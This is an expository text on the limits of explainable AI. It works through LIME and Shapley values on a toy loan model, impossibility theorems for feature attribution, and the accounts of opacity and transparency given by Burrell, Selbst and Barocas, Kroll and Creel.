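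We can run LIME by hand on an applicant with a high income, low debt and a guarantor. There are eight ways of switching her three features on and off, so we can use all of them instead of drawing samples. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, allow all three features in the explanation, and give the eight copies equal weight, as a very large σ would. The best linear fit is

g = 0.75 × guarantor + 0.25 × income + 0.25 × debt.

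For the applicant this adds up to 1.25, although the model's output is 1. As σ shrinks, eventually only the original and the three copies with a single feature switched off have a noticeable effect on the fit. The bank approves all of these, so the best fit approaches g = 1, with a weight of zero on every feature. If we return to equal weights for all copies and allow only one feature, the fit is 0.25 + 0.75 × guarantor, which is the guarantor rule again in numerical form.

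All three results minimise the same formula for the same applicant and model. They differ because we chose different values of σ and K, and the formula does not determine which values suit the applicant's question.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's settings were heuristic and looked for a principled choice. They found it in cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In their method, SHAP, the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. The Shapley value of feature i is

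φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the set. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest are replaced. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which the features before i are exactly those in S.

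Take the same applicant, and let "absent" mean no high income, no low debt and no guarantor. We start with nothing, add her features one at a time, and give the credit to whichever feature turns refusal into approval. There are six orders:

- In the two orders that begin with the guarantor, the guarantor gets the credit.
- In the two that put the guarantor in the middle, income or debt alone has not been enough, so the guarantor gets the credit again.
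- In the two that leave the guarantor until last, income and debt have already secured approval between them, and the credit goes to whichever of them came second.

The guarantor has a Shapley value of 4/6, or 2/3, and income and debt have 1/6 each. The three values add up to 1, which is the difference between approval and refusal.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up a score for each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. *Local accuracy* means that the scores, plus a constant, add up to the model's output. LIME's 1.25 did not meet this condition. *Missingness* means that an absent feature scores zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall. They also show that LIME's procedure will produce Shapley values if the user drops the penalty and changes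 the weights. With three features, the new weights require an exact fit for the copies that keep all the features or none, and treat the other six equally. Minimising the error with these weights gives the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The proof of uniqueness starts from a fixed v, so it can't tell anyone what should stand in for an absent feature. These are the values for the same applicant with three different stand-ins:

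| What stands in for absent features | Guarantor | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| An average over all eight combinations | 5/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/8 |
| An applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the bank approves the comparison applicant too, so there is no difference to share out. If 40 per cent of applicants are like her, she is a natural choice as a typical applicant.

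Lundberg and Lee's own definition replaces absent features with their expected effect given the features that are present. This accounts for correlations in the data but can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the bank's records include a field for whether a guarantor form is on file, and the model never reads it. A form is on file exactly when there is a guarantor, so the two features give the same information and get the same score under this definition. If the software instead assumes that features are independent, which Lundberg and Lee allow as an approximation, the form scores zero, but the software then evaluates the model on impossible applicants, who have a guarantor and no form.

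### Two correct answers for one applicant

The applicant discussed earlier has all three features, with values 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If her guarantor withdraws, the bank still approves her because of her income and debt. If she instead loses her high income or her low debt, the bank approves her because of the guarantor. Removing any one feature does not change the decision, so a method that scores each feature by the effect of removing it would give all three a score of zero.

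Both sets of numbers are correct. The Shapley values divide up the whole difference in outcome between this applicant and one with no advantages, averaging each advantage's contribution over the orders in which she might have acquired her advantages. The zeros mean that losing any one advantage while keeping the others would not change the outcome. An applicant deciding whether to pay a relative to remain her guarantor needs the zeros. If she relies on the guarantor's Shapley value of 2/3 instead, she will pay for something that does not affect the outcome.

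This difference also affects how researchers test explanations. Bodria and colleagues describe a measure called faithfulness, in which a researcher removes features in order of importance and records how the model's performance changes, expecting the most important features to change it most. For this applicant, removing the guarantor has no effect, and the approval turns into a refusal only when income or debt is removed as well. The Shapley values would score badly on this test even though they are calculated exactly. Some of the disagreement that researchers find between attribution methods on real models may therefore arise because the methods measure different things.

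### A limit on shorter descriptions

The loan example had an exact and readable description. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to establish when no method can produce one. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model b, and measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that gives the function's output for every input.

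The central theorem is that an explanation g with K(g) sufficiently below K(b) must differ from b on at least one input. To prove this, suppose g matched b on every input. The shortest program for g would then also be a program for b, so K(b) would be no greater than K(g).

The theorem does not rule out simplifying a neural network without loss, because K depends on what the network computes and not on how many weights it has. Rao's estimate for networks is only an upper bound on K. A program that lists all the weights can compute the same function as the network, but a much shorter program may also compute it. Suppose a bank trains a network with 10,000 weights on the eight kinds of applicant, and it learns to make exactly the decisions in the table above. The points system is then an exact simplification of the network, with three weights and a threshold. Nobody has a general procedure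 for calculating K, so a developer can't use the theorem to find out whether her network has a short exact description.

Program length is also a doubtful measure of what people can understand. Rao equates it with the mental resources a person needs to understand the function. But programmers can shorten code with tricks that make it harder to read, and the shortest program for a model might be harder to understand than a longer one with clear parts. Model size, the measure Guidotti and colleagues used, has the same problem.

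Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input. The guarantor rule is wrong on one combination out of eight, and the harm depends on how many applicants have that combination, which the theorem does not address. Rao adds that the worst error is at least as large as the smallest possible change in any output. This only repeats that there is an error somewhere if the model answers yes or no. If the model can output any probability, the smallest possible change is zero, so the bound does not rule out an error of any size.

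Rao also estimates the length of explanations for smooth models, whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate as the features change. One can always approximate such a model by dividing its inputs into cells and listing one output per cell. With FICO's 23 features and ten slices for each, that makes 10^23 cells. A list this long is sufficient but not always necessary, since a logistic regression on the same features needs only 24 numbers. Rao's matching lower bound for every smooth function can't hold as it stands, because a constant function is smooth and has a very short exact description.

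Local explanations are easier in one sense, because an explanation that stays within a given error everywhere also does so near any particular applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true of the worst error but not of average agreement. The guarantor rule agrees with the bank on seven combinations out of eight, but it is wrong about an applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor, even if she is the one who wants an explanation. Rao claims that local explanations need to grow only very slowly as the user demands more precision. But in the proof, a short program returns the right value for each small region without storing those values anywhere, so it is not clear how much easier local explanations are.

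Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This holds if an explanation has to reproduce the model's whole function and some of the permitted models have no short description. A bank that is required to give its reasons for one refusal has to explain much less. Philosophers also dispute whether an account that is false in places can explain, and a theorem about exact matches does not settle that dispute.

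### Limits on feature attribution

The limits of feature scores need a different argument because the scores aren't a copy of the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider what a person can infer from the scores about how the model behaves near her record. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would lower her estimated risk.

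A method that scores each feature's contribution to a model's output is *complete* if the scores for a record add up to the difference between the model's output for that record and its average output over a baseline. The method is *linear* if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get in a model containing only that feature's effect. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the record.

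Suppose an applicant earns £40,000, the baseline income is £20,000, and income is the only feature. In one model, the estimated risk rises from 0.3 at £20,000 to 0.4 at £30,000, then falls in a straight line through 0.3 at £40,000 to 0.2 at £50,000. In another, it falls from 0.3 at £20,000 to 0.2 at £30,000, then rises in a straight line through 0.3 at £40,000 to 0.4 at £50,000. Both models give the applicant and the baseline the same risk, 0.3, so a complete method must give income a score of zero in both. A raise would lower her estimated risk in one model and increase it in the other, and she can't work out from the score which model the bank has. If the bank adds other features whose effects are separate, linearity keeps the score for income at zero.

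Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, for any behaviour near the record and any score, there is a model with both. They also consider tests that use only the scores to tell whether the risk rises or falls. For any such test, the chance of being right about a model in which the risk rises and the chance of being right about one in which it falls add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which a coin toss also achieves.

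The theorem assumes that features vary continuously around the record, that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models includes bent lines like the two above, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. It does not cover the loan model with three yes/no features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values.

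The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may seldom produce models that behave so awkwardly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined randomly drawn, very simple formulas with one feature. Under their assumptions about the baseline, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, including one about credit approval. They moved one feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range, recorded which direction raised the output, and checked whether the scores would have predicted it. They also tested whether the scores could show if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables, as did plain gradients, which measure the model's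 slope at the record, but no method did well on images.

People read SHAP scores as predictions of the effects of small changes, although a defender of SHAP could answer that the scores compare a record with a baseline and were never meant to predict such effects. The loan applicant, with her 2/3 and three zeros, supports this defence. As an example of the predictive reading, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who examined the entry criteria of clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured survival outcome. In the income example, the score is exactly zero although income matters in both models.

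The theorem leaves several ways to answer the applicant's question. If the model is linear, a user who knows how can work out the answer from the scores. When the features are independent, SHAP's score for a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with a below-average income may therefore see that income raised her risk, even though earning more would lower it. Dividing the score by the difference gives the weight, which shows how a change in income would affect her risk. For any model that has a slope at the applicant's current values, the gradient is reliable if the change is small enough, but it can mislead someone who wants to know about a raise from £30,000 to £45,000.

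A user can instead run the model on altered records. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the model's output can't change faster than a known rate. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials will detect such an effect at least 92 per cent of the time and will never report one that doesn't exist. For ten features that may act together, the number of trials rises to roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially as more features are added. Testing this way is feasible for the handful of features that a bank's applicant can change, but not for every pixel of an X-ray.

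Retraining creates another difficulty, even for someone who can describe each model correctly. Suppose income and credit limit rise and fall together in the bank's data. Two models may then be equally accurate, though one relies mostly on income and the other mostly on the credit limit. A faithful ranking of the features has to change when the bank switches between these models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The core argument takes four lines and has been checked with the proof software Lean, which rules out errors in the logic but can't establish that a particular bank's data meet the conditions. The bank can still rank the features truthfully for the model that refused an applicant, but if she applies again after the next retraining with the same income and credit limit,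 she may get a different main reason.

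## Burrell on why reading the code is not enough

The limits on feature scores apply even to someone who has the bank's model and can run it. Most applicants don't have the model and would not know what to do with it. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished the obstacles that people in this position face, because a remedy for one may not help with another. She wrote about spam filters, fraud detection, credit scoring and similar systems.

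One obstacle is that a company may deliberately hide how its model works to protect a trade secret, avoid regulation or stop people gaming it. Burrell proposes disclosure, which regulators can compel if necessary. If publishing the code would help spammers evade a filter, a trusted auditor can examine it in confidence.

Even when code is disclosed, technical illiteracy remains a barrier, because reading code is a specialist skill that most people lack. The remedy for this is to educate the public and people such as journalists who examine these systems on its behalf.

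Burrell is mainly interested in an obstacle that would remain even if the code were public and everyone could read it. She describes it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Training adjusts a model's numbers to lower the average error, and nothing in the procedure favours numbers that mean something to a person. An auditor can get the numbers through disclosure and learn how the computer combines them, but she may still not know what they mean. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about people competent to understand a model in principle. They may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights to examine, and it would be odd to call them illiterate for that reason.

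Burrell drew on computer science literature and companies' published accounts of their own practices. She also ran and altered some code, in what she called a lightweight audit. She had no access to a company's working system, so her two examples are small programs of the size teachers use in courses.

### A network that reads handwritten digits

The first program is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from the brightness of each pixel in a scanned image. A typical teaching version takes images of 20 by 20 pixels, which makes 400 inputs, and has one hidden layer of 25 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. Each hidden unit multiplies the 400 brightness values by its own 400 weights, adds a constant and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Each output unit does the same with the 25 results, and the program chooses the digit whose output is highest. The network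 has 10,285 weights and constants, all set by training on images that people have labelled.

Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so a programmer can lay out its weights as a picture of the same shape as the image. Burrell prints these pictures, which show where ink makes a unit more active and where it makes it less active. They contain irregular patches of light and dark, rather than the shapes a reader might expect individual units to detect, such as the horizontal bar in a 7 or a closed loop in an 8. Burrell concludes that the network doesn't divide the task into steps that people would recognise.

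The pictures don't quite prove this. They leave out the weights between the hidden units and the outputs, and several units together might detect a loop that none of them detects alone. But they show that someone with every number and a sensible way of displaying them may still be unable to say why the network read a particular 3 as an 8.

### A spam filter

The spam filter is simpler. The software reduces each word of an email to its stem, so that "removed" and "removing" count as the same word. It then checks which words from a fixed vocabulary appear and records the result as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each vocabulary word. Programmers call this a "bag of words" because it discards word order. The filter learns a weight for each word from emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. To classify a new email, it adds up the weights of the words in the email,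 adds a constant, and marks the email as spam if the total is above zero.

Anyone can sort these weights to find the words that count most towards spam, which are ordinary words such as "our", "click" and "visit". Burrell contrasts this list with how people recognise spam. We use genres that the filter has no entries for, such as phishing attempts, sales pitches for Viagra and letters from supposed Nigerian officials with money to share.

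Suppose "our" and "click" have weights of 0.5 each, "visit" has 0.4, and the constant is −1.2. An email that contains all three words and no other weighted words scores 0.2, and the filter blocks it. If the sender removes any one of the three, the total falls below zero and the email gets through. We know exactly how the filter reached its decision and how to change it, but we don't know why "our" should be evidence of spam, or whether the sender was a fraudster or a relative sharing photographs.

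### Code, data and the weights they produce

Burrell argues that the opacity arises from the interplay of code and data. The spam filter's training program can be short and clearly written, but an auditor who reads it will learn only that the filter weighs words, not which words it weighs heavily. Reading the training emails instead will show her what she would call spam, but not how the filter weighs each word. The program computes the weight on "visit" only when it runs on those emails, and it would produce different weights from different emails.

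The argument shows that an auditor has to examine the trained model as well as the code. It does not show that the weights are out of reach, since an auditor with both the code and the data could run the training herself and get them. The digit network adds a separate difficulty, because she may have the trained model and still not understand it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes *prediction opacity*, which concerns the function that a network has learned, from *learning opacity*, which concerns the process that produced it. It argues that learning opacity remains even with full access to the learning mechanism. The auditor can watch every weight change during training and still be unable to explain why the network ended up with these weights and not others.

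Burrell's two small programs refute the idea that publishing code always makes a system understandable, since one counterexample is enough. They are weaker evidence for Burrell's conclusion about large commercial systems. Large systems have more weights and often combine many components built by different teams, which makes them harder to follow. But a larger network might also learn parts that people recognise. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) cites work on networks that learned a pattern matching the human concept "tree", and research suggesting that some systems respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people. We can't infer from a digit network with 25 hidden units which is more common in large models.

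### Two difficulties in Burrell's examples

The digit network and the spam filter are hard to understand for different reasons, which Burrell treats as one. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt her typology and separate the two. They call a model *inscrutable* if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people can't follow them in practice. They call it *nonintuitive* if people can see the rules but can't make sense of why they hold. They add that secrecy and the need for expertise are not unique to machine learning, since people have long faced secret decisions and technical rules.

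Their test of inscrutability is whether a person can work out in her head how the model turns inputs into outputs. They list four properties that affect this:

- In a *linear* model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes.
- In a *monotonic* model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction.
- In a *continuous* model, a small change in an input never makes the output jump.
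- The *dimensionality* of a model is the number of variables it considers.

The spam filter's score is linear and monotonic, so adding "click" always raises it by the same amount. The score is hard to follow only because the vocabulary is large, and a single email uses a small part of that vocabulary. The filter is therefore mostly nonintuitive. The digit network is inscrutable because the effect of darkening one pixel depends on the other pixels.

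This affects the choice of remedy. For an inscrutable model, Selbst and Barocas want a sensible description of its rules, which is what most XAI methods try to supply. A better description of the spam filter would not help, because we already have an exact one. For a model like this, they recommend records of how the developers built it, including the options they rejected. If the legitimate emails in the training data were mostly private letters and the spam came from companies, that would explain the weight on "our" and suggest that the filter may block honest companies. The explanation is then how someone collected the emails, not any element of the algorithm, which is a further difficulty for the relevance assumption.

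### Whether the mismatch is a fact about models or about people

Burrell describes her third form of opacity as a mismatch between the model and the people trying to understand it. Some later authors attribute it more to the model. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) distinguishes accidental opacity, which has avoidable causes such as secrecy or poor documentation, from "per se" opacity, which is intrinsic to the complexity of some models. It recommends reducing the first and managing the second. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, renames Burrell's third form "cognitive mismatch" and takes it to mean that nobody can explain the system's reasoning in terms people can understand. Burrell's examples don't support a claim that strong. They show people failing to make sense of a network's weights, and there may be other ways to understand a network.

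Mann and colleagues think a deep neural network is objectively more opaque than a set of hand-written rules, but that a system can also be clear to an expert and opaque to a layperson. They find Burrell's list incomplete and propose eight sources of opacity. They split the mismatch she describes into two of these: a system may have too many interacting parts, or it may represent information in a way that is foreign to people. Simplifying helps with the first problem, while the second requires translating the representation into human concepts, or creating new concepts if no existing ones fit.

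They add a lack of tools and of resources such as time, money and computing power. Both additions make the mismatch look less permanent. An astronomer with no telescope can't see Jupiter's moons, but we wouldn't call the moons invisible by nature. If a researcher invents a way to find the loop detectors in the digit network, the network will become less opaque to her even though its weights haven't changed. This agrees with Humphreys' definition of opacity.

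Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, goes further and denies that we need to read the weights. On his account, a system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. She grasps such an explanation when she knows what caused an outcome and how changing the cause would change the outcome. If better references would have got an applicant the job, her references explain the rejection, however the software encodes them. He compares this to a volume switch, which people understand well enough without knowing how it works inside.

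The reply works well for the spam filter, where we can delete a word and see whether the classification changes. It works less well for the digit network. We can find pixel changes that make the network classify an 8 as a 3, but a list of pixels is hardly more meaningful than a list of weights. Vaassen's account therefore suits decisions that depend on a few features with familiar names, including many decisions about jobs and loans.

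### Simpler models and tests of outcomes

Burrell considers several ways to reduce the mismatch, including simplifying a model, for instance by extracting a smaller set of features from the data, and avoiding machine learning altogether in some critical areas. She expects simplification to reduce accuracy, because she thinks that models accurate enough to be useful are unavoidably complex. Chen and colleagues' lending model is a counterexample for credit data, but it doesn't show that a simple model can be accurate enough for images, where a single pixel means very little.

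A system can also give its users a reason for each decision. Burrell's example is Gmail, which explains in general terms why it put a message in the spam folder, such as the message's resemblance to other spam. She doubts that such a short reason conveys how the filter works. By contrast, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) claims that equipping systems to explain themselves can address both technical illiteracy and the mismatch. But the two problems differ. For an untrained reader, the system has to put into plain words something that an expert already knows. If no expert knows why the network classified a 3 as an 8, someone first has to find the explanation and check that it is true.

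Burrell also suggests testing what a system does without trying to interpret it, for example by checking whether it treats groups of people differently. In her conclusion she asks for audits of the code, but she thinks these are insufficient by themselves and that it is more important to audit how the algorithm functions.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, bases his approach on testing and design records, and denies that any system is necessarily inscrutable. He concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand. But people chose the system's purpose, selected the data and decided that it worked well enough to use, and those decisions can be documented and reviewed. In his view, complexity is no excuse, because aircraft are also complex and their makers still guarantee their safety. He attributes the remaining opacity to the power that those who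 control a system have over those it affects.

One of Kroll's examples is the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a risk score that supports bail decisions in the United States. ProPublica found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll explains that this disparity follows mathematically because arrest rates differed between the groups and the designers required a given score to mean the same risk for everyone. The disparity appeared in the outcomes, and its explanation lay in the arrest rates and a design requirement, so reading the code line by line would have been a poor way to find either.

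Kroll is right that people can govern a system they can't read, but under his approach, as with the certificates that Afroogh and colleagues propose, a refused applicant wouldn't learn why the bank refused *her*. Kroll accepts this because he would rather have policies that make a system's assumptions public than an explanation for each of its outputs. He also admits that the people who need the design records generally can't get them, which is again a problem of secrecy.

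### Later typologies

Burrell's practice of matching each form of opacity to a remedy has lasted better than her list of three forms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies it to AI governance and identifies six forms. It does not keep technical illiteracy as a separate form, because an institution may be unable to review a system even when its individual experts are competent. Mann and colleagues name two sources of opacity that don't fit easily under secrecy, illiteracy or mismatch. One is a related problem, *epistemic dependence*, where each member of a team has to rely on work she can't assess. The other is lost knowledge, as with old business programs written in COBOL, whose programmers are retiring.

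Other typologies sort opacity by what is opaque instead of by its cause. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists two of them beside Burrell's and warns that they are not equivalent to hers. The philosopher Boge separates how a network learns from what it learns, and Søgaard separates why a network gives an output from why training produced its parameter values. Creel, another philosopher, distinguishes three aspects of a computation that a person might be able to know.

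### AI systems that read code

Burrell wrote before people could ask a language model what a piece of code does. Language models ought to reduce technical illiteracy, because a reader can now get a plain-English account of a program without learning to code. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey of research on software that adapts itself while running, reports that language models have shown potential for explaining code, decision models and system logs. It describes the work on code and decision models as preliminary, and notes that explanations of code typically cover its static aspects, not how it behaves when it runs.

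Language models may since have become better at this, but even a perfect reader would not find the spam filter's weights in its training program. Given the trained filter, a language model could list the weights and probably suggest why "our" appears near the top, but without the training emails its explanation would be a guess. A reader who can't program also can't check the language model's account of the code. Relying on the model replaces her illiteracy with what Mann and colleagues call epistemic dependence, though if she used to ask a programmer, she was already dependent in this way.

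## Creel on three kinds of transparency

Burrell showed that someone can have a program's code, know how to read it and still not understand why the program gives the outputs it does. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) asks what this person is missing. She sets aside secrecy and lack of training, and divides what a skilled scientist or programmer may want to know into three kinds:

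- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

Most of her examples come from science. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. Physicists were considering deep learning for this sorting because it is faster, but they could not then reconstruct why the software kept one collision and discarded another. If the software had a fault, it might discard the collisions they most wanted to see, and they might never find out.

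### The errors that each kind reveals

Climate models often lack functional transparency, even though people wrote the code. Modellers join separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and when the parts don't work together they add kludges, which are local fixes with no basis in theory. After enough of these, nobody may be able to say which algorithm the whole model carries out, or whether an odd result comes from the physics or from a kludge. Creel calls an unwanted result of a kludge an artefact. Genetic programming is another of her examples. Many small programs compete at a task, the winners swap parts and mutate, and no person designs the final program. Its makers know what class of algorithm it belongs to but may not know the algorithm.

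Her example of structural transparency comes from the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project. Its scientists computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors, including errors in numerical integration, that cosmologists had not known about. The scientists already knew the model, so the problem was in how the code implemented it. Such errors are easy to miss because a ready-made integration function may return a plausible number even when it treats the data differently from how the programmer expects, and nothing in her own code will look wrong.

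A program can also go wrong even when its algorithm and code are correct. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data in balloon-borne telescopes, which measure radiation left over from the early universe. To trace such an error, a scientist needs to know about the hardware and the stored data in that particular run.

Creel also counts knowledge of the input data as run transparency. Her example, like Kroll's, is a risk score used in American courts. If the score relies on earlier arrests, and the police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, studying the algorithm or the code won't reveal the bias. The example stretches the idea of a run, since the arrests took place long before anyone ran the program. But it shows that a person can understand a program completely and still miss the cause of a bad output.

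### Whether one kind brings another

Creel claims that each kind of transparency can occur without the others. The cosmologists knew their algorithm but not the errors in their code. A telescope team could know both the algorithm and the code and still miss a flipped bit. Conversely, an engineer may have a neural network's weights, its input and a log of every unit's activity without knowing which rules the network follows.

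The claim is harder to defend for structural transparency without functional transparency. Humphreys expected that scientists who could break a simulation into acceptable steps would also obtain an explicit algorithm. Creel replies that they might follow every step and still not see how the steps interact. Tracing one input to its output is not enough either, because a program can have one simple path, such as one straight to an error message, and thousands of complicated ones. She therefore requires the kind of knowledge that software engineers put into architecture diagrams, which is how the parts of the code relate to each other.

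But she defines structural transparency as knowing how the code realises an algorithm, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this without knowing the algorithm. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) conclude that trained networks are opaque at the level of the algorithm and therefore at the level of structure too. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) likewise finds it unclear how a network's weights implement whatever algorithm it has learned. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because a programmer may understand how each part of a climate model contributes to the result without being able to state a simple rule for the whole.

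*Contextual Trust* (2023) suggests that source code can sometimes provide an acceptable description of the algorithm, but that one can rarely work out the code from the algorithm, since many different programs can implement it.

### Against treating opaque systems as instruments

If scientists can't make a system transparent, they could treat it as an instrument, judging it by its record without asking how it works. Humphreys recommended something like this for simulations that nobody can make transparent. He wanted scientists to improve them by trial and error and stop insisting on transparency. The philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg similarly thought that, for some climate models, no method could show how much each part contributes to the model's successes and failures, and that scientists should therefore not try to find out.

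Creel answers that scientists, programmers and the public all want transparency, and have two good reasons to want it. The first is to explain results. On some leading accounts, explaining a result means identifying the parts of a mechanism and how they interact, and a record of inputs and outputs doesn't show this. The second is to detect artefacts. Scientists often can't check a simulation's result except with another computation, so a record of success is hard to compile.

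Creel grants that full transparency may be impossible but says this is no reason for scientists to give up on partial transparency. Someone whose two software packages give different results needs to understand the code and can ignore cosmic rays, while someone with a damaged detector needs the details of the run. On this view, scientists should first decide what they need to find out and then look for the kind of transparency that would reveal it.

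The argument from explanation depends on a mechanistic account of explanation. Vaassen would not accept that account, holding that it is enough to know what caused an outcome and how changing the cause would change it. The argument from artefacts is stronger, but the cosmology example only partly supports it. The scientists noticed the errors by comparing outputs, as an instrumentalist would have advised, and needed the code to locate and correct them. An instrumentalist could therefore accept that transparency is necessary for repair but deny that it is necessary for trust. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* defends the similar position that astronomers may rely on opaque machine learning where other methods independently check the results. However, it reports that simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque to the people who build them, and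 that this opacity limits what astronomers can do with machine-learning methods that depend on the simulations.

### What explanation methods supply

Creel applies her three kinds of transparency to LIME, which fits a short linear formula to a model's outputs near one case. In her example, LIME explains a diagnosis of flu by the patient's sneezing, headache and lack of fatigue. She counts this as partial functional transparency, limited to one decision. It gives no run transparency. It also gives no structural transparency, because the diagnostic system never builds the linear formula. A list of symptoms may still be what a doctor needs. It can also expose a strange correlation, such as toe injuries counting towards a diagnosis of short-sightedness, but it won't help an engineer find the part of the system responsible for it.

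LIME and SHAP may not provide even "partial functional transparency". The bank's rule about income, debt and guarantors can take the form of a decision tree, a points system or a neural network with 10,000 weights. If all three approve the same people, LIME and SHAP will return the same scores for all three under the same settings, because both methods use only the model's outputs. For the same reason, neither these scores nor a surrogate with perfect fidelity can reveal which algorithm the bank is running. These methods tell us about the function in the mathematical sense of which inputs lead to which outputs. *Contextual Trust* reads Creel's word "functional" in this sense, but her own definition requires knowledge of the algorithm, and she describes LIME's explanation as "ersatz". An applicant can find out what would have changed the bank's decision without knowing the algorithm, but an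 engineer who has to predict how the model will behave on unusual applications may need to know it.

Feature scores also leave out details of the particular run, such as the input values. Suppose a clerk types an applicant's income as £4,000 instead of £40,000. An accurate attribution will show that low income raised the applicant's estimated risk, but she can get the decision corrected only if she also sees the figure the model received.

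In her doctoral dissertation, *Opening the Black Box*, Creel (2021) adds that attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output, will mislead people unless they also have an explanation of why the other parts are irrelevant and why small changes to the input don't change the output. For example, highlighting a dog's ears in a picture doesn't show why the grass behind the dog made no difference, or whether the network would still recognise the dog in dimmer light.

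Creel's example of run transparency in machine learning is DeepDream, a visualisation tool from Google. Researchers started with an image of random noise and repeatedly altered it, keeping the changes that moved the network's output towards a label such as "dumbbell". The resulting images contained dumbbells with pieces of arm attached. The researchers guessed that the network had never been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel classes the method under run transparency because it exposed this feature of the training data. But the images directly show what the trained network responds to, which seems closer to functional transparency. The researchers would have had to check the training photographs to confirm their guess.

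The arms counted as an artefact only because the researchers had already decided what a dumbbell is. Creel remarks that people make dumbbells to lift them, so an arm could reasonably belong to the concept. Transparency revealed the pattern, but people had to judge whether it was an error.

### Which algorithm a trained network has

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. Creel acknowledges in a footnote that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. She uses "functional transparency" for both and invites others to subdivide the term.

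If "the algorithm" means the training procedure, ordinary neural networks are functionally transparent. Duede and Davey point out that students in a first course often write the procedure themselves. But a refused applicant would learn nothing about her own case from the procedure, since the same procedure could have produced a network that approved her.

"The algorithm" might instead mean the learned function. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, observes that from one point of view deep networks are "nothing but parametrized functions" of their data. If knowing that function were enough for functional transparency, a developer with the weights would already have it, and there would be nothing left for XAI to explain to her.

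Duede and Davey mean something between the two, which they illustrate with an example from mathematics. In 1977 Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The program checked 1,834 graphs and ran for over a month, so nobody can verify its work by hand. Yet Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which graph the program was checking and how, because it followed the steps they would have followed themselves. Duede and Davey compare this with a hypothetical neural network that mathematicians have trained to classify graphs as four-colourable or not, and that has never made a mistake. The mathematicians may know which graph the network is processing but not how it reaches its answer. They lack a description of its procedure that is more general than a list of weights and more informative than a table of inputs and outputs.

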